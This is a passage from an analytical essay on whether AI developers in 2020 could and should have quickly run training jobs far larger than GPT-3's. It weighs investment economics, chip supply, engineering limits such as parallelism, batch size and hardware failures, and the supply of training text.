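A firm that waited could also expect a lower price. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), released in the same month as the GPT-3 paper, estimated how quickly better algorithms were reducing the compute needed for a fixed result. It found that by 2019 developers could match the performance of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with 44 times less compute. The requirement had halved about every 16 months. Chips also improved over the same period. At the original pace of Moore's law, their gain would have been 11-fold, which multiplies with the gain from algorithms.

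If the same rate applied to language models, a result that cost $1 billion in 2020 would cost about $600 million after a year and $74 million after five, even with no improvement in chips. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) later estimated a faster rate, with the compute needed halving about every nine months. Its 95% range is 3.6 to 25 months, which would put the cost after a year between about $100 million and $720 million. Both studies concern image recognition, so a firm applying either rate to language models in 2020 would have been guessing.

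Waiting saved a lot of money. Cheaper computing cut the price of a training run with 100 times GPT-3's compute by about 90% in four years, not counting any improvement in algorithms.

A policy of waiting has two problems. The first is that the price of a given result will be lower next year too, so a firm that follows the policy strictly never buys. At some point the income from having the model must outweigh the saving. The second is that a firm that waits misses what it would learn by training large models. Luan told Latent Space that developers can gain much of the important knowledge only by working at the largest scale, and that much of it is never published. A firm that waits may pay less but not know how to use what it buys.

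### A billion dollars on a 70% chance

In a short exchange about whether the bet was worth making, a commenter on the July 2020 forecast asked if there was more than a 30% chance that Google was right, at least for the next five years or so. The commenter argued that applying enormous compute to the algorithms of 1997 would have improved them, but perhaps not enough to make anything people would buy, and that the same might be true in 2020. Even if a very expensive run produced something valuable, such as a self-driving car, competitors would eventually catch up, and the profit earned before then might not cover the cost.

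The forecaster readily accepted at least a 30% chance that Google was right. But he thought anyone who believed this would be mad not to spend a billion dollars on the remaining 70% chance of being first to market with a trillion-dollar technology. By his figures, the expected value was $700 billion, or 700 times the cost.

The argument wrongly treats a 70% chance that Google was wrong to hold back as a 70% chance that one particular firm would win a trillion-dollar prize. For the firm to win that prize, scaling must continue to work, a model of this size must be good enough to open up the market, and the firm must keep a good part of the value as profit. Suppose the first condition has a 70% chance, the second has a 10% chance, and the firm keeps 1% of the $1 trillion. The expected value is then $700 million, which is less than the cost. If the firm keeps 10%, the expected value is $7 billion.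 The result therefore depends much more on the share of the value the firm can keep than on the 30% chance that Google was right.

The exchange also treated the decision as all or nothing, although a firm could have run a smaller trial first. Suppose a run with 100 times GPT-3's compute costs $1 billion now, and a run with 10 times GPT-3's compute costs $100 million. The trial takes a year and reveals whether the full run would succeed. By then, better algorithms have lowered the price of the full run to $600 million, but competitors have used the year to take part of the prize. The expected profits are:

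run now = p × V − $1 billion

trial first = p × [(1 − d) × V − $600 million] − $100 million

Here p is the chance of success, V is the firm's profit from a successful model before training costs, and d is the share of that profit lost through the delay. If the trial shows that the full run would lose money, the firm stops and has spent only the $100 million.

| Chance of success | Prize | Share lost by waiting | Run now | Trial first | Best choice |
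|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $20 billion | 10% | +$1 billion | +$1.64 billion | Trial first |
| 1% | $20 billion | 10% | −$800 million | +$74 million | Trial first |
| 10% | $20 billion | 50% | +$1 billion | +$840 million | Run now |
| 70% | $1 trillion | 10% | +$699 billion | +$629 billion | Run now |
| 70% | $500 million | 10% | −$650 million | −$100 million | Neither |

With a one-in-ten chance of a $20 billion prize, the trial is better unless the delay would cost the firm more than 42% of the prize. With the forecaster's figures, a loss of 0.07% is enough to make an immediate run better. Commoditisation can leave the firm too little profit to justify either option, as in the last row, even though the technology will probably work.

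The trial is also less useful if it predicts the full run poorly. If it gave no information, its advantage in the first row would fall from $640 million to $100 million, all from the lower price of the later run. It could even mislead. A firm that judged GPT-3's arithmetic by the 13-billion-parameter version, which got most three-digit additions wrong, would have cancelled the full model.

These prizes and probabilities are invented, and nobody in 2020 had reliable values for them. They show that two managers could agree on the scaling laws and the price of chips and still reasonably reach opposite decisions. The industry as a whole took something like the gradual route, through PaLM and GPT-4.

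### Demand after ChatGPT

ChatGPT's success in late 2022 settled much of the doubt about customers. In May 2022, Gwern had predicted that large firms would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. Gwern calls this the essay's most important wrong prediction in a later note to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*. ChatGPT panicked the large firms into competing, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, ordered its two AI labs to merge and work on a rival.

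According to Gwern, nobody inside or outside OpenAI foresaw how popular ChatGPT would be. It was a somewhat improved version of an existing model with a more convenient web page. If OpenAI did not expect so much demand, it was reasonable for other firms to doubt it too. ChatGPT's popularity gave those firms a new reason to invest but no new information about the scaling laws, which fits the view that they had been waiting for evidence of returns. Their response could also be explained by earlier disbelief in scaling, since a popular product may persuade people who were unconvinced by a graph of losses.

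By 2026 demand was enormous. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the three months to September, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. At that rate, the company takes about five days to bring in $1 billion, the cost of the project that seemed so bold in 2020.

Anthropic's profits are harder to judge. It made an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million in the previous one. It blamed this mainly on the high price of computing power bought at short notice. Its costs also included $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' charitable donations. Excluding these charges and share-based pay, its operating margin was 15%, down from 19%.

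The headline losses are much larger but are weak evidence of whether AI models pay for themselves. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that Anthropic had a net loss of $104 billion in the first nine months of the year, of which $94 billion was an accounting charge related to financing agreements.

There are some signs of commoditisation. Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second quarter and the third, and Nolan suggests that competitors' lower prices may be the reason. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so the cuts and discounts removed about a tenth of the growth it would otherwise have had. Competition has not driven profit to zero, as the pessimists of 2020 feared it would.

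It is still unclear whether the investment as a whole will pay off. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of its revenue at the current rate. AP reports that $70 billion of this is due within 12 months.

Anthropic's revenue is also an imperfect measure of the returns to scaling, since McCandlish credited better algorithms with much of the recent progress. The figures show that good models can sell in huge quantities, but not that a firm would have earned its money back on a model trained in 2020 with a hundred times GPT-3's compute and the methods of the time.

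### How much an economist would have invested

Economic models can help separate the reasons for low spending. In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a simulation of AI and the world economy, investment in chips and research lets AI take over more tasks. This raises output, and some of the extra output pays for more chips. The simulation solves for the investment path that maximizes people's consumption over time, with future consumption discounted.

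In the basic version of Epoch AI's simulation, the decision-maker knows exactly how much compute it takes to automate each share of the economy's tasks. An optional setting removes this certainty and lets investors revise their beliefs as results come in. Epoch AI expects uncertainty to reduce investment and slow automation. Building up computing capacity quickly is also expensive in the simulation. The uncertainty and the expense both give a well-informed investor reasons to start small, even one who is open-minded about scaling.

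A firm doesn't receive all the value of the AI research it pays for, so it invests less than would be best for society, even when its budget is right for its shareholders. OpenAI, for example, paid for the GPT-3 experiment and published a result that every competitor could learn from. *The Scaling Hypothesis* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener's remark that the one secret worth keeping about the atomic bomb was that it was possible to build one. A firm that lets a competitor prove that something is possible saves the cost of finding out.

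However, *GATE* cannot show what Google should have spent in 2020. It models a single planner acting for society and leaves out competition between AI companies, so it does not account for commoditisation. It also assumes that more compute leads to more automation, which is what sceptics doubted.

### What internal documents could show

The later success of large models does not prove that the cautious firms were irrational. If ten firms each turn down a different billion-dollar project with a one-in-ten chance of success, one of them will probably look foolish later, even if all ten decided well. Judging a decision requires knowing what the firm could have known at the time and whether it considered the matter seriously. Excellent reasons to wait do not show that a firm decided well either, because it may never have thought about them.

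Budget documents from 2020 would be the best evidence. If Google's managers received a proposal for a run of $100 million or more, estimated the revenue and decided to wait for a better price or a clearer product, that would support the explanation that they had reasonable doubts. If they dismissed the idea without an estimate, or if researchers did not propose it because they expected ridicule, that would support Gwern's explanation. Records of rejected requests for chips would help test Luan's account. Minutes of a meeting about GPT-3 would be especially useful if they recorded what result would have changed the managers' minds.

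One document of this kind is public, although it comes from Microsoft and predates GPT-3 by a year. In June 2019, Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, emailed its chief executive, Satya Nadella, and co-founder Bill Gates about AI. The US government released the email, heavily redacted, as part of its antitrust case against Google. Quartz reports that Scott had at first been "highly dismissive", but became "very, very worried" when he looked into how far Microsoft trailed Google in its ability to train models. According to Thurrott's *Fear of Google Pushed Microsoft to OpenAI Partnership*, he described Microsoft's core deep-learning teams as very small and their ambitions as constrained.

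Nadella forwarded the email to Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, telling her it explained why he wanted "to do this" (Nadella and Scott, 2019, *Thoughts on OpenAI*). Confino (2024) credits the exchange with starting the company's investment in AI.

The email partly supports Gwern, since a senior executive admits dismissing this kind of work before examining it. But it also shows how quickly that attitude could change, and fear of a competitor seems to have mattered more than any calculation of returns. Microsoft then invested $1 billion in OpenAI, which already believed in scaling, and left its own small teams to catch up later. Nobody has published a comparable record of what Google's managers thought in the summer of 2020.

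## Why money could not at once buy a much larger training run

A firm that believed in scaling and had $1 billion to spend on it might still have been unable to spend the money quickly. The bold July 2020 forecast acknowledged this problem. It said that connecting 500,000 V100s was a very different challenge from connecting 500, but that engineers could probably find a way. In a 2023 online discussion about overhangs, one participant wrote, "One does not simply spend $1B on compute," but admitted to not fully understanding why.

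A much larger training run is partly an engineering problem, because thousands of chips have to work on one model almost as if they were a single computer. It also depends on supply, because somebody has to make the chips and build a data center with enough power for them.

The forecaster overstated the jump by starting from 500 V100s, which would have taken a full year to train GPT-3. OpenAI used 10,000 for about two weeks, so half a million would have been 50 times as many as engineers had already connected, rather than 1,000 times.

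One reader of the forecast suggested that a developer who could not connect enough chips to train one huge network could train a hundred smaller ones separately and combine their answers. The reader conceded that this might not work as well. It would also weaken the case for spending the money, because the scaling laws predict the loss of a single larger model, not of a hundred copies of GPT-3 combined. Each answer would also take more compute, since a user would have to run all hundred networks. Under the 2020 advice on model size, the same training compute would instead produce a single model about 29 times as large as GPT-3.

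### Splitting one model across many chips

A large model does not fit on one chip. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (Smith, Patwary and colleagues, 2022) describes how Microsoft and NVIDIA trained a model three times the size of GPT-3. Training takes about 20 bytes of memory per parameter: 6 for the parameter itself, 6 for its gradient (the adjustment computed from the latest text) and 8 for running averages that smooth the adjustments. 530 billion parameters therefore need more than 10 terabytes. An NVIDIA A100, the successor to the V100, holds 80 gigabytes, so just storing the numbers takes over 130 of them.

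Developers divide the work in three main ways:

- In data parallelism, each group of chips has its own copy of the model and processes different text. The groups combine their gradients before every update, so that the copies stay identical.
- In tensor parallelism, several chips share the calculations within each layer of the network. They have to exchange results after every one or two multiplications, so engineers usually keep them inside one server, where connections are fastest.
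- In pipeline parallelism, different chips hold different layers and pass their results along like workers on an assembly line. This needs the least communication, but the later chips are idle while the line fills and the earlier ones while it empties.

Microsoft and NVIDIA used all three to train Megatron-Turing NLG. They split each layer across eight chips and grouped the layers into 35 stages, so one copy of the model occupied 280 chips. They then ran several copies side by side.

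The idle time in a pipeline depends on how many pieces of text go through it before the next update:

efficiency = M / (M + P − 1)

where M is the number of pieces and P the number of stages. With eight times as many pieces as stages, the chips are busy about 90% of the time.

Smith and colleagues timed the system on 280, 350 and 420 servers with eight chips each. Going from 280 servers to 420 gave them 50% more chips but only 35% more speed, because each chip's speed fell from 126 trillion operations per second to 113 trillion. The batch, the text processed between two updates, stayed at 1,920 sequences, so adding copies of the model left fewer sequences for each copy to process. If each piece is one sequence, the formula accounts for a little over half the loss in speed per chip.

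The same formula implies that 537,600 chips running 1,920 copies of the model would be busy about 3% of the time. Each copy would get a single sequence per update, so only one of its 35 stages could work at a time. Engineers would choose a different layout, but they would still need more text in each batch to keep so many chips busy.

### Why larger batches stop helping

Increasing the batch size helps only up to a point. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) explained why, two years before GPT-3. The gradient from a batch is an estimate of the gradient over all the training text. When the batch is small, the estimate is mostly noise, so doubling the batch makes each update nearly twice as useful. Once the estimate is accurate, doubling the batch doubles the computation per update but barely improves the update.

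They summarised the trade-off in one equation:

(S / S_min − 1) × (E / E_min − 1) = 1

Reaching a given loss at the critical batch size takes twice the minimum number of updates and twice the minimum number of training examples. To get within 10% of the minimum number of updates, a developer needs 11 times the minimum number of examples. Compared with training at the critical batch size, this saves 45% of the updates but uses 5.5 times as much compute.

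McCandlish and colleagues tested the theory on eight tasks, including image recognition and the game Dota 2. It predicted the largest useful batch size to within about a factor of ten, which is only a rough guide for planning a purchase of half a million chips. They also found that the largest useful batch size rises as the loss falls, so better models can use larger batches.

Meta used this when it trained Llama 3.1 405B. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta started with batches of 4 million tokens and doubled the batch size twice during training. Even with batches of 16 million tokens, going from 8,192 chips to 16,384 lowered utilisation from 43% to 41%, because each copy of the model had less text to process per update.

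These figures are about twice the 20% that OpenAI achieved with GPT-3. The improvement came partly from newer chips and partly from better software, even though Llama's cluster was larger.

Data movement also limits the size of a training run, whatever the budget. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, modelled runs lasting three months. Above about 10^28 FLOP, chips spend so much time moving data that utilisation falls markedly, and above about 10^31 FLOP, the run cannot finish within three months.

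The second limit comes from the time a signal takes to travel between chips. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* gives an example with 120 layers and a delay of 9 microseconds per exchange. Each update needs four exchanges per layer, one after another, so it takes at least 4.3 milliseconds however many chips there are. A three-month run can therefore make at most about 1.8 billion updates. A larger model needs more text, and therefore more updates unless each update processes a larger batch. Epoch AI considers larger batches the most promising way to raise both limits. Under one estimate of how fast batches can grow, training runs could be a hundred times larger before becoming inefficient.

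Even the lower limit is about 32,000 times GPT-3's compute. The estimate is for newer chips and good software, so it does not show that OpenAI could have scaled its 2020 system that far. But it suggests that no basic limit on moving data prevented a run 100 or 1,000 times larger.

### How often a large run stops

In ordinary training, all the chips move from one update to the next together, so one broken chip stops the whole run. Engineers replace the chip and restart from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's state.

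Suppose each chip fails independently, once every five years on average. The average time between stops is then five years divided by the number of chips. The last column assumes each restart takes ten minutes.

| Chips | Average time between stops | Share of time spent restarting |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 44 hours | 0.4% |
| 10,000 | 4.4 hours | 4% |
| 100,000 | 26 minutes | 38% |
| 500,000 | 5 minutes | All of it |

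With half a million chips, even if each chip were very reliable, the next failure would usually come before the run had recovered from the last one.

Meta's first attempt to match GPT-3 shows how hard this was even with about 1,000 chips. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes training a model with 175 billion parameters on 992 A100s, and the team also released its logbook. Over two months, hardware failures contributed to at least 35 manual restarts. Each time, engineers paused the run, tested the machines, removed the suspect ones and went back to a checkpoint. They took more than 100 servers out of use, and Zhang and colleagues inferred from this that the system had also restarted itself at least 70 times.

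At the best speed Meta's team reported, the planned 300 billion tokens would have taken about 25 days to process. Failures and other problems therefore seem to have taken at least as much time as the training itself, even though Meta had plenty of money, better chips than OpenAI had used, and a published description of GPT-3 to follow.

By 2024 Meta could handle a much larger run with far less trouble. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 466 stops in 54 days of training on about 16,000 chips. Of these, 419 were unplanned, and about 78% of the unplanned stops had confirmed or suspected hardware causes. Software handled nearly all the stops, and engineers had to intervene significantly only three times. The run still spent more than 90% of its time on useful training.

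Other records allow a check on the five-year assumption. The survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) reports that one or two chips failed each week in the 384-chip cluster that trained BLOOM, an open language model. *TrainMover* (2024) cites Meta's figure of 7.9 hours between failures for jobs on 1,024 chips. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives Meta's more recent figures for about 32,000 chips and for 100,000.

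| Run | Chips | Time between stops | Years between stops, per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 384 | 3.5 to 7 days | 4 to 7 |
| OPT-175B | 992 | About 14 hours | 1.6 |
| Meta jobs on 1,024 chips | 1,024 | 7.9 hours | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, unplanned stops | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 5.8 |
| Later Meta job | About 32,000 | About 2.6 hours | 9.5 |
| Meta at the largest scale | 100,000 | 18 minutes | 3.4 |

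The last column is the time between stops multiplied by the number of chips. The figure for 32,000 chips assumes eight chips per server. The comparison is loose because BLOOM's figure counts only chip failures, while others include software bugs and faulty cables. Five years is still a reasonable round number, though it would have been optimistic for OPT. Meta's runs became several times more reliable per chip between OPT and the 32,000-chip job, but some of that gain disappeared at 100,000 chips.

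### Runs that go wrong without stopping

A run can also fail while every chip is working, if the loss suddenly rises and stays high. This happened repeatedly during the training of OPT-175B. The team usually went back to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. It also tried a simpler method of updating the parameters, but the model soon stopped improving and the team switched back.

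Zhang and colleagues had noticed a related problem at 1.3 billion parameters. Some parts of the training text caused sudden jumps in the gradients, so they left those parts out. Small trials can reveal some causes of instability, but this one did not prevent trouble at full size.

*The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) reports that when such spikes occurred while training Falcon-180B, an open model, the team returned to a checkpoint and skipped the next billion tokens. Llama 3.1 405B had few spikes, and none required Meta to intervene. In about two and a half years, instability had gone from a serious, recurring problem to a minor one.

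Faulty hardware can cause similar damage without any obvious failure. Salpekar and colleagues describe chips that kept running but returned wrong numbers. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion jumped by more than 10 million, and engineers had to work out which server held those parameters before they could find the fault. On the 32,000-chip job, numerical errors caused 37 interruptions, which Meta traced to seven machines. Some of the investigations took days.

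### Training on 100,000 chips

Salpekar and colleagues found that the usual way of training became very wasteful at around 100,000 chips. A failure occurred every 18 minutes and a restart took up to 10 minutes, which could leave only 8 minutes for training, or 44% of the time. On the 32,000-chip job, the same approach had spent 95% to 97% of the time training.

Restarts also get slower as a cluster grows. Setting up the connections between chips took 17 seconds with 16,000 chips but about 200 seconds with 98,000. The first update after a restart could take several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal one. The network also has to span several buildings, and a message between buildings takes 30 times as long as one between chips in the same rack.

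Meta divided the cluster into 10 to 20 large groups, each with its own copy of the model, so that when a chip fails, only its group stops. That group then copies the current state from a healthy group while the rest process the next batch. At the end of that update, it contributes a gradient of zero, which lets it receive the combined result and rejoin without delaying the others.

This cut the delay per failure from 10 minutes to 3 and raised useful training time to 80%, so the same chips did 1.8 times as much work. The evidence is fairly thin, however. Meta ran only one experiment at full scale, with 98,000 chips, because such tests use so many resources. It extrapolated the effect on model quality from a test with 256 chips.

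Meta did some of the preparation before it had the cluster. Its engineers built a simulation that ran on ordinary processors and found that the procedure for agreeing which groups were healthy would take 9 seconds at full scale. They cut this to 0.7 seconds, and the real cluster later performed the same way. A determined firm in 2020 could have started similar work while it waited for chips, but it would have lacked the experience of smaller runs that Meta used to decide what to simulate.

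### Buying chips and finding somewhere to put them

The forecaster estimated that GPT-3 had taken about 500 V100-years to train. A run 100 times larger would take 50,000 V100-years, so finishing it in a year would require 50,000 chips, which would cost $500 million at $10,000 each. At OpenAI's measured speed, about 40,500 chips would be enough.

The forecaster put GPT-3's $5 million of chips at about 1% of NVIDIA's quarterly data-centre sales, which implies sales of $500 million, but sales in early 2020 were around $1 billion a quarter. A project a hundred times larger would therefore have taken about half of NVIDIA's data-centre output for a quarter, or an eighth of a year's output if the firm spread its purchases over the year. Four firms doing this at once would have needed two quarters of output. He recognised that several such projects could use up the supply.

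Gaming cards were much cheaper for the same amount of arithmetic, but they could not easily replace data-center chips like the A100. Even the RTX 4090, released in 2022, can exchange only 64 gigabytes per second with other devices, compared with 600 for an A100, and it has less than a third of the A100's memory.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) estimates how long developers wait for computing capacity at different levels of spending.

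| What the developer must do | Investment in compute | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power station | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory substantially | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

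These figures are for the 2025 market, and a large order might have taken longer to fill in 2020, but they help estimate when a hundredfold run could first have finished. A firm could have bought 40,500 V100s in about six months and trained for a year. Or it could have bought four times as many, for about $3.2 billion, and trained for three months, but it would probably have had to build a data centre first. Either way, the model would have been ready 15 to 27 months after the decision.

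For a firm that decided in July 2020, that means between October 2021 and October 2022. OpenAI finished training GPT-4, which used about two-thirds of that compute, in August 2022. Supply and building times alone could explain most of the delay, but only if OpenAI decided soon after GPT-3, and nobody outside the company knows when it did.

Electricity would have been a constraint only if a developer wanted to finish the run quickly. At GPT-3's energy use per unit of compute, a run 100 times larger would have drawn about 15 megawatts if it lasted a year. Finishing in 15 days would have taken about 360 megawatts, more than the 300 that xAI's first Colossus data centre needed when it was the world's largest AI supercomputer. Power is a bigger constraint on later runs. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that a developer who wants new power stations must plan three to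 five years ahead.

A determined company can make the wait much shorter than usual. xAI built Colossus, with over 100,000 chips, in 122 days, although Epoch AI puts the typical time for such a project at one to two years. Production can also grow quickly once there is demand. The chipmaker TSMC made 1 to 2 million H100s in all of 2024. Epoch AI reports that in the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped Google TPUs with the computing power of 2 million H100s, twice as much as in the quarter before. The number of chips rose by about 65%, and the rest of the increase came from more powerful designs.

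Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that every tenfold increase in a developer's stock of compute would add about a year to the wait, and that growth would soon slow. It expected investors to check the returns from each step before paying for the next, so longer waits would also delay their decisions.

The slowdown has not yet appeared in the two leading companies' spending. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that OpenAI's stock of compute was growing 2.2-fold a year. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimated that compute spending was growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic, even though demand for chips still exceeded supply.

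### An overhang that takes years to use

People who believe there was an overhang in 2020 can reply that developers overcame all these obstacles once somebody paid for the work. Software began restarting runs automatically, training became more stable, utilisation doubled and chip production rose. On this view, the obstacles explain a delay but not why the work began so late.

The reply is largely right about what happened, but developers solved these problems with experience as well as money, learning from each run how to manage the next. One participant in the 2020 discussion had wondered whether developers had to train a model with 100 billion parameters before they could learn to train one with a trillion. Meta's record fits that suggestion, since its engineers went from 992 chips to 16,000, then 32,000 and 100,000, and met new problems along the way. It does not show that they needed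 every step, or that a larger budget could not have shortened the sequence.

New chips helped as well. A run with a hundred times GPT-3's compute would take about 40,500 chip-years on V100s at GPT-3's speed, but about 6,800 on A100s at OPT-175B's best speed. A firm could have finished it in three months with about 27,000 A100s, close to the 25,000 that OpenAI reportedly used for GPT-4. Using fewer chips also means fewer failures and less text in each batch. NVIDIA announced the A100 in the same month as the GPT-3 paper, so a firm that wanted to scale up immediately would have had good reason to wait for it.

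The size of the overhang depends on how much larger the run had to be. For a tenfold increase, OpenAI needed no new chips. The 10,000 V100s that trained GPT-3 in 14.8 days could have done ten times as much computation in about five months, at a rental price of about $53 million. At OPT's failure rate, the run would have stopped about every 80 minutes, which would have been very hard on the engineers but probably would not have kept them from finishing it. Yet the largest known run used less than three times GPT-3's compute until PaLM in April 2022. Neither a shortage of chips nor the difficulty of connecting more of them can explain that gap, so doubts about the returns, or other uses for the chips, must account for much of it.

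A hundredfold increase was also possible, but probably not in less than 15 months. Stein-Perlman defines the overhang as how much larger developers could quickly make the largest training run. If "quickly" means within a year, the overhang in 2020 was closer to tenfold than to a hundredfold.

Money could not buy a thousandfold increase in training compute in 2020. The run would have needed about 405,000 V100s, and if each chip failed once every five years, a failure would have stopped it every six or seven minutes. In 2026, Meta published its method for coping with a quarter as many chips. At the speed of Grok 4's training, the same compute would take 70,000 H100s about three months (about 17,600 H100-years), but nobody could buy an H100 in 2020.

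## Whether training data would run out first

A larger model also needs more text. In 2020 some readers of the scaling-law papers thought a firm could buy all the chips it wanted and still have too little text to train on. They thought so because the formulas in the main paper contradicted each other at only slightly more compute than GPT-3 had used, and because the world's supply of usable text is finite.

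### Two laws that could not both hold

Kaplan and colleagues advised spending compute (C) mostly on model size, so the training text would grow only as C^0.26, or 1.8 times for every tenfold increase in compute. But a larger model overfits more easily, memorising its training text instead of learning patterns that also apply to new text. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that the text should grow as C^0.54 to prevent this, or 3.5 times for the same increase in compute.

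The conflict also appears in the predicted loss. When text is the limit, loss falls as D^−0.095. If the amount of text grows with compute as C^0.26, the lowest loss it allows falls as about C^−0.025, but the compute law predicts that loss falls twice as fast, as C^−0.050. Beyond some compute budget, the compute law therefore predicts a lower loss than even an infinitely large model could reach with that much text.

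Kaplan and colleagues estimated that this would happen at about 10^4 petaflop/s-days, with a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of about 1.7. GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, so a run less than three times as large would reach that point. They warned that the figures could be ten times too high or too low. They also suggested that a model at that point might have learned everything reliable that text can teach, in which case 1.7 would be roughly the loss that remains because language is unpredictable.

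The July 2020 forecast listed this breakdown among the possible obstacles to a rapid scale-up. A commenter, citing a blogger's analysis, argued that GPT-3 was already almost at the limit and that the real constraint was data. The forecaster found it strange that nobody else had raised the point, and suspected that he had misunderstood it. He was unsure what caused the limit, but thought it more likely to be the short, 1,024-token passages that Kaplan and colleagues had used than language itself.

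Gwern replied that the crossing point was very vague and could lie anywhere from 10^4 to 10^6 petaflop/s-days. GPT-3 was still on the predicted curve, and it processed passages twice as long, which had probably pushed the crossing point further away. This reply was only partly convincing, because the tenfold margin that Kaplan and colleagues gave runs from 10^3 to 10^5, which includes GPT-3, and Gwern's range left out the part below 10^4.

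In October 2020 Henighan and colleagues proposed an explanation. A small model learns only part of what it could from a passage the first time it processes it, and a larger model learns more. As long as models miss a lot, making them larger is an efficient way to get more out of the same text. Once a model learns nearly everything the first time, only new text helps. Henighan and colleagues expected the compute curve to bend at that point and follow the data curve, and the best split between model size and data to change. They had studied the problem mainly with small images, where changing one exponent by 5% moved the crossing point a long way.

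The full-size GPT-3 already seemed close to the limit set by its data. One blogger concluded that training on text alone would not stay productive much beyond GPT-3, and that a smarter successor would also have to learn from images or other data.

Developers soon passed the crossing point. Megatron-Turing NLG took almost exactly 10^4 petaflop/s-days in 2021, and GPT-4 took about 24 times as many. Larger models kept getting better, but the 2020 laws were wrong in roughly the way Henighan and colleagues had expected. DeepMind's *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) found that developers should increase text and model size at about the same rate. Text then grows with compute as about C^0.5, close to the C^0.54 that Kaplan and colleagues had calculated for avoiding overfitting.

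DeepMind's formula for the loss has this form:

loss = 1.69 + A / N^α + B / D^β

A, B, α and β are fitted constants. The forum post *A quick note on AI scaling asymptotes* points out that loss levels off at 1.69 under this formula, whereas it keeps falling under the 2020 law. A commenter added that the new law apparently resolves the contradiction. It does so because the model-size term is always positive, so a real model can never do better than an infinitely large one trained on the same text. The 1.69 figure is very close to the 1.7 of 2020, partly by luck, since the two groups used different text.

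The contradiction was therefore a sign that the 2020 advice called for too little text. It meant that large models would need much more text than people had planned for, not that scaling was about to stop.

### Ten trillion tokens or thirty

The forecaster assumed that the text needed grows with the square root of compute. A run with 1,000 times GPT-3's compute would then need 300 billion × √1,000 tokens, or about 9.5 trillion, which he rounded to 10 trillion. He thought the world's 130 million books alone contained more than that, and that books were a small part of everything people write, so he would have been surprised if data had been the limit.

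Whether training data would run out first depends heavily on the rule used to estimate how much data a model needs. The last column below uses the rule of thumb that people drew from DeepMind's result, about 20 tokens per parameter.

| Compute relative to GPT-3 | Kaplan and colleagues' advice (C^0.26) | Square root of compute | 20 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 trillion | 0.3 trillion | 1 trillion |
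| 10 | 0.5 trillion | 0.9 trillion | 3.2 trillion |
| 100 | 1 trillion | 3 trillion | 10 trillion |
| 1,000 | 1.8 trillion | 9.5 trillion | 32 trillion |

At 100,000 words each, 130 million books hold 13 trillion words, or about 19 trillion of GPT-3's tokens. That is twice what the forecaster thought a thousandfold run would need, but only about 60% of what such a run would need under the later rule.

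Most of those books were also not available as computer files. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) estimated that there were 10 to 30 million e-books, and that all digitised books contained 0.6 to 1.8 trillion words. That is at most 2.6 trillion tokens. To use the rest, a developer would have had to find and scan the books, and deal with the copyright on many of them. Even at $10 a copy, 130 million books would cost $1.3 billion, more than twice the rental price of a run with 100 times GPT-3's compute. The forecaster was right that enough text existed for the run he had in mind, but he underestimated how difficult it would be to collect.

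### Estimating the world's stock of text

Villalobos and colleagues, most of them at Epoch AI, estimated when training sets would become as large as the stock of text. They projected the growth of training sets in two ways. The first extended the historical trend, in which language datasets had doubled in size about every 16 months. The second used forecasts of available compute to calculate how much text a compute-optimal run would need.

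They combined five estimates of the stock of text of any quality, based on such things as the number of internet users and the size of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The estimates ranged from about 100 trillion words for Common Crawl to more than 100,000 trillion for all recorded speech and writing. The combined figure was 740 trillion words, with a 90% range from 69 trillion to 71,000 trillion.

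They interpreted this range by asking who could get that much text. One rich company such as Google could very likely obtain 100 trillion words, and all the large technology companies together could perhaps obtain ten times as many. Getting ten times that would take years of worldwide effort, with people recording all their text messages, phone calls and video meetings.

Developers preferred books, scientific papers, news, web pages that readers had recommended, and other text that had passed some kind of filter. Villalobos and colleagues estimated this high-quality stock at only 9 trillion words, with a range of 4.6 to 17 trillion. It was growing by 4% to 5% a year, far more slowly than training sets. They predicted that developers would use it up around 2024, and almost certainly before 2027. Lower-quality text would run out between 2030 and 2050.

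In July 2024, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which it had trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That was more than the 2022 estimate of the world's stock of good text, which was 9 trillion words, or about 13 trillion tokens. Training sets passed that estimate almost exactly when forecast, so the forecast was accurate about their growth, but it underestimated how much good text there was.

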